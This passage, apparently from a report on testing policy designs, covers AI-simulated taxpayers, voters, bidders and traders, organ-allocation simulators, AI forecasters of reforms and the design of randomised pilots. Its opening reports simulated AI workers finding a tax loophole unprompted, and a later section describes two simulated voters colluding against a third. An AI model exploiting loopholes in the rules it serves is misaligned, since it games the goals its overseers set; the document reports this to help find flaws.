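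The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax. High earners shifted income between years when rates fell at higher incomes, but not under American rates, which rise with income. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins a year and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 60. The workers found this loophole without anyone describing it first, and a tax authority would want to know about it before introducing such rates.

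The planner's tax schedules were less useful. Moving the most skilled workers to another part of the map changed which incomes the planner taxed most, and the researchers could not explain the rates intuitively. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several researchers who build such systems, points out that the original planner taxed all incomes at more than 50% and low incomes at up to 80%. Low earners still gained overall in the game, because their equal share of the revenue exceeded the tax they paid. But few governments would consider such rates, and the review cites them as an example of what can happen when simulated participants don't behave like people.

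In 2020 Zheng and colleagues also tried one of the planner's tax schedules on people, paying them an average of $11.26 for about half an hour. They removed trading from the game because they could not design a trading screen that people found usable. They also cut the income thresholds to a third, because people produced less than the simulated workers. The schedule did about as well as Saez's formula on the planner's own score, where it clearly beat only having no taxes. It beat all the alternatives on another measure, which gives more weight to poorer players.

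The trial used one fixed schedule, so it did not test the planner that had scored 16% higher by resetting its rates each year. But the trial exposed behaviour the simulation had missed. People blocked one another's way to the wood and stone, and trapped each other in corners.

### Workers run by a language model

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the trial-and-error learners with a language model. Their simulation has 100 workers, all run by the same small model. Each worker gets a short biography and a skill level based on American census data, and chooses how many hours a week to work. One sample biography describes a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels higher taxes punish success. A planner, also run by a language model, adjusts the tax rates.

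Participants needed time to adapt to each tax change. The planner reached 62% of the best achievable welfare when it changed taxes every 8 steps and 90% when it waited 128 steps.

According to the paper's abstract, the planner's taxes improve on Saez's, but the detailed results show the opposite. In the test with the seven American tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over current American rates. The researchers found another schedule by searching around the planner's solution and labelled it as Saez's. That schedule raised welfare by 114%.

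Both percentages depend on the language model's predictions. In this test, a worker's welfare drops sharply if the model predicts that someone with that biography would be dissatisfied with the taxes. Karten and colleagues did not try the taxes on people, so they don't know whether real entrepreneurs would react as the model predicts.

The simulated workers could also elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. Political writers have warned about such majorities for centuries, and the model's training text probably includes many of their warnings, so the result is weak evidence that the simulation could predict a real election.

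### Designing a rule to win votes

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, based its simulated participants on records of real players and tested the resulting rules on thousands of new players. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used a game with four players and ten rounds. In each round the players receive coins and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among them. One player receives 10 coins a round. The other three receive equal amounts, from 2 to 10 coins each depending on the version of the game.

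The researchers took three standard rules as rivals for the AI. Suppose the richest player contributes 5 of 10 coins, one poorer player contributes all 4 of theirs, and the other two contribute 2 of their 4. The fund grows from 13 coins to 20.8, and the rules divide it as follows:

| Player | Coins contributed | Equal split | Payment by coins contributed | Payment by share of own coins contributed |
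|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest | 5 of 10 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Poorer, gives everything | 4 of 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Poorer, gives half (each of two) | 2 of 4 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Under the equal split, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute, so contributions decline over time. Paying by coins contributed removes this problem but preserves the players' starting inequality. Paying by share helps the poorer players, but here the richest player puts in 5 coins and gets back 4.2.

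To design a fourth rule, the researchers first collected about 4,000 records of people playing under various rules. They trained neural networks to imitate the players by predicting each one's next contribution from what all four had, gave and received. To predict votes, they used a player's payout relative to the coins they started with, which they found mattered most. In their model, a player with 4 coins a round who receives 4 more coins in total under one rule than under another votes for it about 80% of the time.

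The planner then adjusted its rule over many simulated games to win as many of these votes as possible. Afterwards, new people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, learning each only by playing. They voted for the one they preferred, then played four more rounds for money. The rule for these rounds was drawn at random, with each rule's chance equal to its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

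The AI's rule took 66.2% of the votes against the equal split, 60.8% against payment by coins contributed, and 54.5% against payment by share. When the starting coins were most unequal, it took 47.4% against payment by share, a result that chance could explain. The AI's rule is a stricter version of payment by share that returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins.

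The researchers also trained a planner on perfectly rational simulated players, who learned to maximise their own coins. Of 736 people who tried both planners' rules, 57.2% preferred the one based on human data. The rival rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who had enough votes to win. But the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When all four players started with 10 coins, the two rules were nearly identical and split the vote about evenly. The human data therefore mattered most where the rule treated people unequally, as many taxes and benefits do.

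Experienced players who divided the fund themselves did no better than the rational design. The researchers trained 61 of them as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In a test with 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the AI's rule to the referees' decisions. Unlike the AI's rule, the referees could take earlier rounds into account, but they gave poorer players too little in return for large contributions.

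Koster and colleagues see the method as a way to develop proposals, and would leave policy decisions to elected representatives. They do not take these results as support for "AI government", and they warn that a planner that maximises votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense.

### Keeping a shared pool going

In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's planner had to maximise the money that players took home over a whole game. Four players shared a pool of 200 coins. In each round a rule handed out coins from the pool, and the players decided how many to return. Returned coins grew by 40%, but the pool couldn't exceed 200. If the rule handed out the whole pool, the players had to return about 143 coins, or 71%, to refill it.

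In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four rules. The proportional rule gave players coins in proportion to what they had returned in the previous round, and the mixed rule was halfway between this rule and equal shares. A game could last at most 40 rounds, though the players did not know this.

| Rule | Games that reached round 40 with at least one active player | Games that reached round 40 with all four active |
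|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| AI's rule | 65% | About 36% |

Under the proportional rule, players who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next and could never recover. Often only one player kept the pool going. The AI's rule also cut players off, but usually for only a few rounds, and it adjusted how much it gave out to the size of the pool. Players took home about 150% more under the AI's rule than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the other three. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4, on a scale where 0 means that everyone gets the same.

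The imitation networks predicted these results closely, although they were trained on people playing under equal, proportional and mixed rules, not the AI's rule. Predicting behaviour under a new rule is stronger evidence than fitting old data, but this evidence comes from one game. The networks also predicted that games under the AI's rule would last 271 rounds on average, and no group played more than 40.

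After studying the AI's rule, the researchers wrote a simpler one that they could explain. The simpler rule kept the pool going equally well, and players liked it more. An authority that receives a complicated rule from an AI system can likewise ask for a simple version that people have tested against the original.

### Behaviour that nobody has recorded

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a paradox in this method. Designers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but they need people to live under the rule to get the data for the model. Lucas raised the same difficulty about economic forecasts. One remedy is to alternate between collecting data and redesigning the rule. In a study that the review describes, researchers began with a random rule for dividing the fund, collected votes, trained new simulated players and designed a better rule. After about seven rounds, the rule was more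 popular than strong rules that people had devised. The researchers could repeat the process because the game was short, but a government can't reform its tax system seven times to train a model.

Imitation also misses shifts from one equilibrium to another. The review's example is the telephone, which spread suddenly once enough people had one. The 1,000 traders in the earlier tax example could shift just as suddenly from all being honest to all cheating. A network trained only on years when everyone was honest would predict honest returns even after a chaotic reform. Researchers can instead try to infer what people want and work out what they would do under new rules. But this method can also go wrong, because people rarely reveal what they would do in unusual situations.

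Participants may also manipulate the training. Suppose a city runs trial fares for taxis and trains a planner on how drivers respond. Drivers who know this can refuse low-fare trips they would normally accept, so that the planner recommends higher fares. The review warns that neither the training process nor the finished rules are guaranteed to resist strategic behaviour. It describes the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage and reports that researchers in the field do not consider such designs ready for real use.

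### Language models as bidders and traders

Simulated people based on a general language model need no new human data, and they are cheap. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, spent less than $400 on more than 1,000 auctions with one model, compared with about $15,000 for a similar study of people. In the latest version, from September 2026, they compare five models with published experiments on human bidders. They measure how far the average bid is from the best bid in theory, as a percentage of the average best bid:

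| Bidders | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

People find first-price auctions harder because they have to work out how far to bid below what the item is worth to them. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini also made larger errors in these auctions, and the other formats that were easier for people were mostly easier for the models too. But the models' errors often differed from people's in size and direction. In second-price auctions, most people bid more than the item is worth to them, whereas 81% of GPT-4o's inaccurate bids were too low. A seller who used GPT-4o to forecast revenue could therefore be badly misled.

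GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost perfectly in these auctions, so its bids did not show which format people find harder. A more capable model can therefore be a worse stand-in for people. Llama, the smallest model, reversed the human order of difficulty. The three models that reproduced the human order date from 2024 and early 2025, so an authority that uses a newer model has to check it against known human results first.

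Even those three did not always respond to a change as people do. Experiments have found that people bid more honestly in a second-price auction when the instructions describe their bid as the price at which they would drop out of a rising auction. This wording reduced the errors of GPT-4o and Claude but raised Gemini's from 5.0% to 9.3%. Shah and colleagues explain that Gemini already bid close to its value and had little room to improve, which could explain a lack of improvement but not why its errors nearly doubled.

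Which institution performs best can also depend on the model. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four simulated buyers and four sellers the same values and costs under five sets of trading rules. Averaged over four models, the traders achieved 88.6% of the possible gains when a central procedure matched all bids and offers at once, but only 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs. They achieved 71.5% in a continuous double auction, where traders arrive one by one and accept or post offers.

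These averages hide large differences between the models. Gemini's traders achieved 81.0% in paired bargaining and 35.2% in the double auction, while Claude's achieved 33.2% and 81.4%. An authority choosing between those two institutions would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which model it used. Chupilkin did not test people, so the study can't show which model's traders behave more like them, but earlier market experiments give reason to expect a double auction to do well. An authority should use several models and treat a ranking as doubtful if their results conflict.

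*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that language models report their preferences truthfully much more often than people do under deferred acceptance, the procedure that Boston adopted for its schools. A town that tested the procedure on language models might therefore underestimate how many families will misreport. But the paper is mainly about AI systems that act on people's behalf. If families let such systems fill in their lists, the town will also need to predict how the models behave.

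### What a pass permits

If a proposed rule does well with simulated participants and then with volunteers whose data the designers did not use, an authority can reasonably prefer it to the rivals it beat and plan a pilot, but should not treat the measured gain as a forecast. Passing these tests does not change a proposal's classification from needing a trial to routine unless the simulator has also predicted the results of real reforms.

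A failure can be more informative than a success. If simulated workers find a way to avoid a tax, officials can check by hand whether it would work for real taxpayers. Simulated workers are good at finding such loopholes because they can play the same game millions of times. Paid volunteers are better at exposing spite and confusion, as when players trapped one another in corners, so both tests are worth running.

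Paid games leave out much of what people can do in a real institution. In DeepMind's first study, the richest player could respond to a bad rule only by contributing less, and that was enough to ruin the rational design. A rich taxpayer can also hire an accountant, lobby the government or move abroad. The players received their coins at random, so the study does not show how people would vote if they had earned the money. They played with strangers for 20 to 30 minutes and earned at most £8, which gave them little time or reason to look for loopholes. They also learned the rules by playing, while the public would first hear about a real reform from officials, journalists and opponents. Koster and colleagues accept that people may respond differently to a rule someone has described to them.

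An authority can fill some of these gaps before it runs a pilot. It can recruit people the reform would affect, explain the rule to them as it would to the public, and let them talk to one another. It can also let players leave the game with their coins and pay a large bonus to anyone who finds a way to beat the rule.

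## Comparing a simulator's past forecasts with what happened

A simulator that predicts how paid volunteers play a game may still be wrong about a real reform. If people have used it to forecast earlier reforms, an authority can compare those forecasts with what happened.

### How to make the comparison

The comparison is fair only if nobody could change the forecast after seeing the result. Before a reform starts, someone other than the simulator's builders should store a dated copy of the program, its data and its forecasts, along with the instructions it received if it is a language model. A language model's training data must also end before the results become public, or the model may simply repeat them. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by social scientists, adds that researchers must not use the test results to tune the model or choose its instructions.

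After the reform, the authority checks whether the forecast got the direction of change right, then the size, then the effects on particular groups. It should also compare the forecast with the plain forecast that nothing will change. One way to do this is to calculate

skill = 1 − [sum of (f − y)²] / [sum of y²],

where f is each forecast change and y is the change that occurred. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who always forecasts no change scores 0. Suppose three reforms raise employment by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a simulator forecast rises of 2, 4 and 6. It got every direction right and ranked the reforms correctly. But its errors are also 1, 2 and 3 points, the same as those of the no-change forecast, so its skill is 0.

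Ideally, y is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the reform. Comparing the year before the reform with the year after also includes the effects of everything else that changed in that time.

### Sharing livers and lungs over wider areas

American officials have long used simulators when they set the rules for allocating organs from deceased donors, a separate system from kidney exchange. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients runs these simulators, which replay the records of real donors and patients. For each donated organ, the program ranks the eligible patients under the rules being tested and makes offers down the list. A statistical model of past decisions estimates the chance that each offer is accepted. The registry then reruns the same donors and patients with only the rules changed.

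In June 2013 a reform called Share 35 gave the sickest liver patients priority over a wider area. *Liver Simulated Allocation Modeling* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2018) compared the simulator's forecasts with the records from before and after the change. The simulator correctly forecast a higher transplant rate, a lower death rate among waiting patients, fewer discarded livers and more sharing between regions. It overestimated the increase in sharing and the number of deaths, and underestimated the number of transplants. A forecast of no change would have missed all four changes, so this is a success for the simulator, although other changes in those years may have helped its forecasts match the records.

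The lung reform is a less convincing case. Until November 2017, hospitals offered lungs first to patients in the donor's local area, whose boundaries were historical and uneven. After a court order, officials replaced these areas with a circle of radius 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. *Validating thoracic simulated allocation model predictions for impact of broader geographic sharing* (Lehr, Skeans and Valapour, 2020) compared the forecast with what happened in the year before the change and the year after.

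The rates are per 100 waitlist-years. Two hundred patients who each wait six months make up 100 waitlist-years, so if all of them received lungs, the transplant rate would be 200.

| Rate per 100 waitlist-years | Old rules | New rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants, forecast | 137.5 | 137.0 | −0.4% |
| Transplants, observed | 206.9 | 202.5 | −2.1% |
| Deaths, forecast | 13.6 | 12.8 | −5.9% |
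| Deaths, observed | 15.8 | 16.7 | +5.7% |

Lehr and colleagues, who work with the registry, called the simulator a reliable predictor because it had forecast no meaningful overall change and none occurred. The observed changes were small enough to be due to chance. But assuming that the rates would stay exactly the same would have been about as accurate. Starting from the observed death rate of 15.8, that assumption misses the later rate by 0.9, while the simulator's forecast fall of 5.9% misses it by 1.8. For transplants, assuming no change misses by 4.4 and the simulator's forecast misses by 3.6.

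The simulator forecast slightly more transplants for patients with pulmonary fibrosis and similar diseases, and slightly fewer for those with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Neither change occurred. It also forecast a 15% rise in the transplant rate of the most urgent patients. The observed rate rose by 11%, but with so few patients this could be due to chance. The rate fell at the smallest transplant centres, where the simulator had forecast no change, but these centres had only 152 patients on their lists over the two years.

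### Why the lung forecast missed

The simulation used data on patients and donors from 2009 to 2011, and the court order left the registry no time to update it. By the time of the reform, the share of patients aged 65 or over had risen from 18% to 31%. The number of lung donors rose by 41% between 2011 and 2018, partly because of opioid deaths. Hospitals also had new equipment for preserving lungs, and in 2015 officials had revised the formula for ranking patients.

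Lehr and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to rely on the forecast change between two sets of rules rather than the forecast rates themselves. This works if the old data distort both rates equally, but the mix of patients can also affect the change. Suppose a new rule moves ten lungs to fibrosis patients. Each fibrosis patient's chance of getting a lung rises by 2.3 percentage points if they make up 435 of 1,000 patients, roughly as in the simulator, but by only 1.8 points if they make up 556, as they did by 2018.

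The simulator also assumes that hospitals will list patients and accept organs as they did under the old rules. A hospital that can now receive lungs from further away may become choosier about which it accepts, or list patients it would have turned down. This is Lucas's objection again, and using newer patient records can't remove it, because they were also collected under the old rules.

*Creating synthetic populations in transplantation* (Gunsalus, Rose and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial remedy, a program that generates artificial patients and donors with realistic combinations of characteristics. Users can change the mix to match a future they expect. Extending recent trends to 2027 gave 70% fewer patients in the group that includes cystic fibrosis, largely because new drugs have improved these patients' lungs. The artificial populations closely matched past registry records, but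 this does not show that the projected mix will be right.

### New simulators, old rules

Two organ simulators published in 2026 fit the past well, but their builders have not yet shown that the simulators can predict a reform's effects. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from records for 2017 to 2019. The team adjusted six settings to match four measures from those years, including the number of unused lungs. The simulator then produced 621 unused lungs, compared with 622 in reality, and 507 deaths on the waiting list, compared with 516. The match on deaths is better evidence because deaths were not one of the four measures, although the simulator takes much of each patient's history from the same records.

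Shin and colleagues also ran the simulator on patients from 2016. It produced 276 deaths, compared with 163 in reality. But they had kept the allocation rules that began in late 2017, so the error reflects both the wrong rules and any faults in the simulator. They call this a robustness check rather than definitive validation. The United States changed its lung allocation rules again in March 2023, which makes a fairer test possible. The program is designed to let users replace the rules without rebuilding the rest, so the team could freeze a version built on earlier data, put in the 2023 rules and compare the forecast with what followed.

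*A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* (Kakavand, Coemans and colleagues, 2026) simulated kidney transplants from 2006 to 2017. The simulator matched the real total of 19,517 transplants, but this was almost guaranteed because the number of kidneys available each year was an input. The time from starting dialysis to transplant is a harder test. The simulated median was 6.95 years, nearly 14 months longer than the real median of 5.81 years.

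They then simulated abolishing a programme that gives kidneys from donors aged 65 or over mainly to patients of the same age. In the simulation, younger adults waited less and older patients had worse access. Nobody has abolished the programme, so this forecast can't be compared with a real outcome, but it may still help officials see who stands to lose.

The registry's own scientists do not want people to read such results as predictions. In *Principles for simulating the organ allocation system*, Wood, Weaver and colleagues (2024) say that a simulation estimates what would have happened in a past period under different rules. They recommend testing it against a recent period and changing as little as possible apart from the rules. They criticise a liver study for raising the number of donors without updating the mix of donors or the waiting list, which produced a situation unlike any recent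 year. Their caution is reasonable, but officials choosing rules for the future still need to know how far past simulations have differed from later results.

### Language models as forecasters

An authority can also ask a language model directly what a reform will do. Researchers have mostly tested such forecasts against the results of experiments, where a comparison group shows what would have happened without the intervention.

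In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested a model on 1,261 findings from 276 field experiments published between 2000 and 2024. For each finding, the model chose between the true conclusion, its opposite and a statement that there was no relationship. It was right 78% of the time. Random guessing would score 33%, but journals mostly publish effects, so someone who always ruled out "no relationship" might score about 50%. The model was almost always right on 71% of the findings and almost always wrong on 18%, so asking it repeatedly would not have exposed the mistakes in that 18%. It did particularly badly on findings about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Many of the papers could have been in its training data, and the test covered only the direction of effects.

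Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, had a model simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The forecast effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies made public only after the model's training data ended. *Prediction of Social Science Experimental Results Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version, reports a correlation of 0.90 for those studies. But the forecast effects were consistently too large, and a forecaster that exaggerates enough can have a perfect correlation and no skill, as the employment example shows. The correlations were also lower in 15 very large studies that each tested many treatments, though pooled experts did no better there.

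The strongest evidence so far is Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). Vivalt gave language models the published plans of economic studies and asked them to forecast the size of each effect without internet access. The main test covered 1,459 effects from 36 papers released in 2026. The table shows each model's average squared error on the 862 effects from the 21 papers released since May, and the knowledge cutoff its developer reports.

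| Forecaster | Knowledge ended | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.0213 |
| Average effect in the other papers | – | 0.0348 |
| No effect | – | 0.0400 |

GPT-6 Astra's skill compared with the no-effect forecast is therefore about 0.47. Half its errors were smaller than 0.053 standard deviations, which is about one point on an exam where pupils' marks have a standard deviation of 20 points. Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the studies.

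Leaked results probably explain little of this success. Vivalt excluded any paper whose findings had appeared early, for example in a seminar abstract, and asked the models to report any result they recalled. They reported none from the papers in the test but some from excluded papers. Opus 4.6, whose training data ended at least eight months before the papers came out, also forecast almost as well as Astra.

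The models also gave ranges that were meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of results fell inside the ranges. GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained only 65% of results.

These forecasts could help a minister choose between two tutoring schemes, but most of the experiments tested treatments within existing institutions. A tutoring trial, for example, does not change how every school competes for pupils. Of the 39 studies Vivalt first collected, only two examined policy changes without random assignment: school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. The models also tended to forecast more accurately when the study's plan was longer, but proposals for new institutions often leave important details open.

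*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on policy evaluations from published research and found that they systematically failed when the result was counter-intuitive. An adviser would be most useful in those cases, since officials can usually guess the obvious results themselves.

*No Note Is an Island* (2026) describes a test much closer to what an authority needs. It covers five real rule changes in the system that users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, use to fact-check one another's posts. The researchers estimated what activity would have been without each change, then counted a difference of more than 20% from that estimate as an increase or decrease. Language models and 12 people familiar with the system answered the same 40 questions, using only information from before the change. The correct answers were 16 increases, 13 stable results and 11 decreases, so always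 answering "stable" would score 33%. Because the 40 questions cover only five rule changes, they provide much less evidence than questions about 40 separate reforms would.

### The minimum record for an AI adviser

Before relying on an AI adviser's forecast of a reform, an authority should ask for:

1. dated forecasts for at least five separate reforms of similar institutions, including all the forecasts that turned out badly
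2. results that became public only after the model's training data ended
3. smaller errors than a forecast of no change and than the average effect of similar past reforms
4. separate results for the groups that matter most to the decision
5. ranges that contained the result about as often as the adviser said they would.

A test on five reforms is easy to pass. Someone tossing a coin has a 3% chance of getting all five directions right, but if four reforms in five move in the direction their sponsors promise, an adviser that repeats those promises has a 33% chance. The authority therefore needs to check the forecast size of each change as well as its direction, and to test more than five reforms if most of them turned out as promised.

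The record also applies only to the version of the adviser that made the forecasts. In Vivalt's test, most of the recent models performed similarly, but among the simulated bidders described earlier, a more capable model was a worse stand-in for people. When a developer replaces the model, the authority can have both versions forecast the same reforms until the new one has its own record.

If an adviser meets all five conditions, the authority can treat similar proposals as routine even if they would otherwise need a trial. High-risk proposals still need a full pilot. Most advisers will not have such a record yet, and for a new kind of institution there may be no similar reforms to forecast. In either case, the authority can use the forecasts to choose which proposals to pilot, and store the adviser's forecast of each pilot's results before the pilot begins.

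## Running a pilot

Most of the work of running a pilot comes before it starts, because an authority can't fix a bad comparison after seeing the results.

Suppose a tax office receives a proposal for a new filing system. Currently 50% of small traders file on time, and the office would adopt the new system if it raised this to 55%.

### Running the new rules without effect

The office can first run the new system alongside the old one without letting it affect anybody. The office copies each return into the new system, records what that system would have done, and sends the trader the old system's answer. This exposes software faults and cases the rules don't cover, and shows how much staff time the system needs. The staff who handle the real returns shouldn't see the new system's answers, because they might start to follow them.

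A run without effect can't show how people would behave under the new rules, because the traders are still filing under the old ones.

### Choosing the unit and drawing lots

The office next decides whether to assign the new system to individual traders, to tax offices, to towns or to whole markets. Assigning individuals gives the most precise answer for a given number of people, provided the two groups don't affect each other. Here they might, because traders in the same town share accountants, and an accountant who learns the new system for some clients may start filing earlier for all of them. The office would then do better to assign whole towns.

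Whoever runs the pilot should draw lots to decide which towns try the new design, because towns that volunteer probably have better staff or fewer problems. Sorting similar towns into sets and drawing lots within each set can make the towns that try the design more like those that don't. In a French trial of job counselling, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues sorted 235 local areas into 47 sets of five and drew lots within each set (*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, 2012).

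### How large the pilot has to be

If the office can assign traders individually, it needs about

n = 2 × 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²

traders in each group. Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, 0.05, and p is the average of the two rates, 0.525. The number 7.85 reflects a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is about 1,570 traders per group.

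If the office assigns whole towns, it needs more people, because traders in the same town resemble one another and each extra trader adds less information. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying n by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of traders measured in each town and ρ is the correlation between traders in the same town. With 200 traders per town and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or 10.95. The office then needs about 17,200 traders in each group, from 86 towns.

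| What the office assigns | Traders measured per town | Towns per group | Traders per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual traders | – | – | 1,570 |
| Whole towns | 50 | 109 | 5,450 |
| Whole towns | 200 | 86 | 17,200 |
| Whole towns | 1,000 | 80 | 80,000 |

Measuring more traders in each town soon stops helping. The office needs at least 79 towns per group, however many traders it measures. With 20 towns per group and 200 traders in each town, it could reliably detect only a rise of about 10 points or more.

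Low take-up makes the problem worse. If only 35% of the traders offered the new system use it, a gain of 5 points among users becomes 1.75 points among everyone offered it. The office then needs about 12,800 traders per group, even if it assigns traders individually. Take-up of 35% is realistic, since that share of the people offered counselling in the French trial enrolled.

### Outcomes, stop rules and length

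Before the pilot starts, the office should publish the main outcome, the date it will be measured and the analysis the office will run. If the office tests 20 unrelated outcomes and the new system changes none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

The office also needs a rule for when to stop the pilot. If it tests for an improvement at five evenly spaced points and declares success the first time the result looks significant, the risk of finding an improvement that isn't there rises from 5% to about 14%. The office should either wait until the planned end date to judge success or demand stronger evidence at each early check. It can reasonably stop the pilot for harm on weaker evidence, for example if more than 2% of traders receive a wrong tax bill in any month.

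The pilot has to last long enough for people to learn to game the rules. A trader who notices a loophole while filing one year's return may not use it until the next, and the trader's accountant may then tell other clients. Two filing seasons are therefore a sensible minimum. The office can find loopholes sooner by paying accountants to look for them.

A long pilot can still mislead if everyone knows when it will end. Traders won't buy software for a system they expect to be dropped, and some may rush to use a benefit while it lasts, like the firms in Lucas's example of a one-year tax credit. The office can reduce both effects by announcing beforehand that the pilot towns will keep the new system if it meets the published target.

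Someone with no stake in the result should analyse the data. The office should also let a second team repeat the analysis from the original records, because the choice of which records to leave out can change the answer.

### When there is only one institution

A central bank can't test a new rule in randomly chosen regions, because the whole country shares one interest rate. Surveying more people doesn't solve this. If outcomes for people in the same town have a correlation of 0.05, data from that town, however large it is, are worth no more than data from 20 unrelated people, and the same arithmetic applies to a country. The bank also can't separate the effect of the new rule from the effects of everything else that happened in the same year.

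A central bank can test a new interest rate rule without adopting it, by recording at each meeting what rate the rule would have set. After a few years, this record would show whether the rule would cause wild swings in the rate or break down when data arrive late, but not how borrowers would respond.

The bank can also test some parts of its work by switching between old and new rules. If it lends to commercial banks through a weekly auction, it can choose the old or new format at random each week. This works only if bidders can't easily wait for the format they prefer, and if one week's result has little effect on the next. An interest-rate rule fails the second condition because people take out loans for years based on the rates they expect.

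For such a rule, the bank has to rely on evidence from other countries that have tried something similar, and on comparisons of results before and after the change. Both are weaker than a randomised pilot, partly because countries often change their rules during a crisis and might have recovered anyway. A bank with only this evidence should start with a smaller change that it can reverse.

### Effects on people outside the pilot

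A pilot can show a gain that comes entirely from the comparison group's losses. Suppose a town has 100 job-seekers and 40 vacancies, so 40% of them find work. The government counsels half of the job-seekers, and they take 25 of the jobs. Now 50% of the counselled group and 30% of the others find work. A simple pilot would show a gain of 20 percentage points, although 40 people find work with or without the counselling.

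Crépon and colleagues designed the French trial to detect this. Eligible people were under 30, had at least two years of higher education and had been out of work or short of work for months. In each set of five areas, the researchers randomly assigned the share of eligible people in each area to whom private agencies would offer counselling, which was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which individuals would get the offer. In areas at 0%, nobody had to compete with counselled job-seekers.

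Among people who were out of work at the start, those offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job after eight months than people in the same areas who weren't offered it. But the people who weren't offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no counselling. The net gain for people offered counselling was therefore about 0.4 points, whereas comparing people only within the same areas would have put it at 2.5. The 2.5-point gap within areas had disappeared after twelve months, according to a summary of the trial by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials.

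The evidence for displacement is weaker than these figures suggest, and even a trial of 235 areas was barely large enough to measure it. The fall of 2.1 points was significant only at the 10% level, and it did not clearly grow as more people were offered counselling, though one would expect it to. Crépon and colleagues thought this might reflect low statistical power. Only about a third of those offered counselling took it, and 45% of the people surveyed said they already had some work when the trial assigned them. Eligible people also made up only 19% of young job-seekers, so raising the share offered counselling from 25% to 75% changed competition for jobs only slightly. Displacement was larger, at 7.7 points, in the areas where jobs were scarcest, which fits their explanation.

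Spillovers can also hide a success. India's rural employment scheme entitles each household to up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. The state of Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric payment cards for the scheme, which reduced theft and delays. Researchers randomised the order in which 157 sub-districts, averaging 62,500 people each, received the cards. *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2023) found that the reform raised the earnings of households in the scheme by 14%. But 86% of the gain in income came from outside the scheme, through higher private wages and more private work.

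The researchers argue that private wages rose because workers could now turn down bad offers and rely on the scheme instead. If the state had given cards to random households in each village, their neighbours would have received the higher private wages too, so comparing the two groups would have missed most of the benefit.

Some of the effect spread even beyond the sub-districts. The working paper version, *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (2017), reports that private wages in June were 6.5% higher in sub-districts with cards than in those without. Wages had also risen in comparison areas near villages with cards, and allowing for this raises the estimated effect to 10.6%. An authority can make the same check by recording where its pilot and comparison towns are and testing whether the comparison towns nearest the pilot changed more than distant ones.

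The people running a pilot should also check whether it leaves anyone worse off. Returns to land fell in India, which suggests landowners paid for some of the workers' gain, but the main survey covered only households registered for the scheme.

### Pilots that run under better conditions than the real reform

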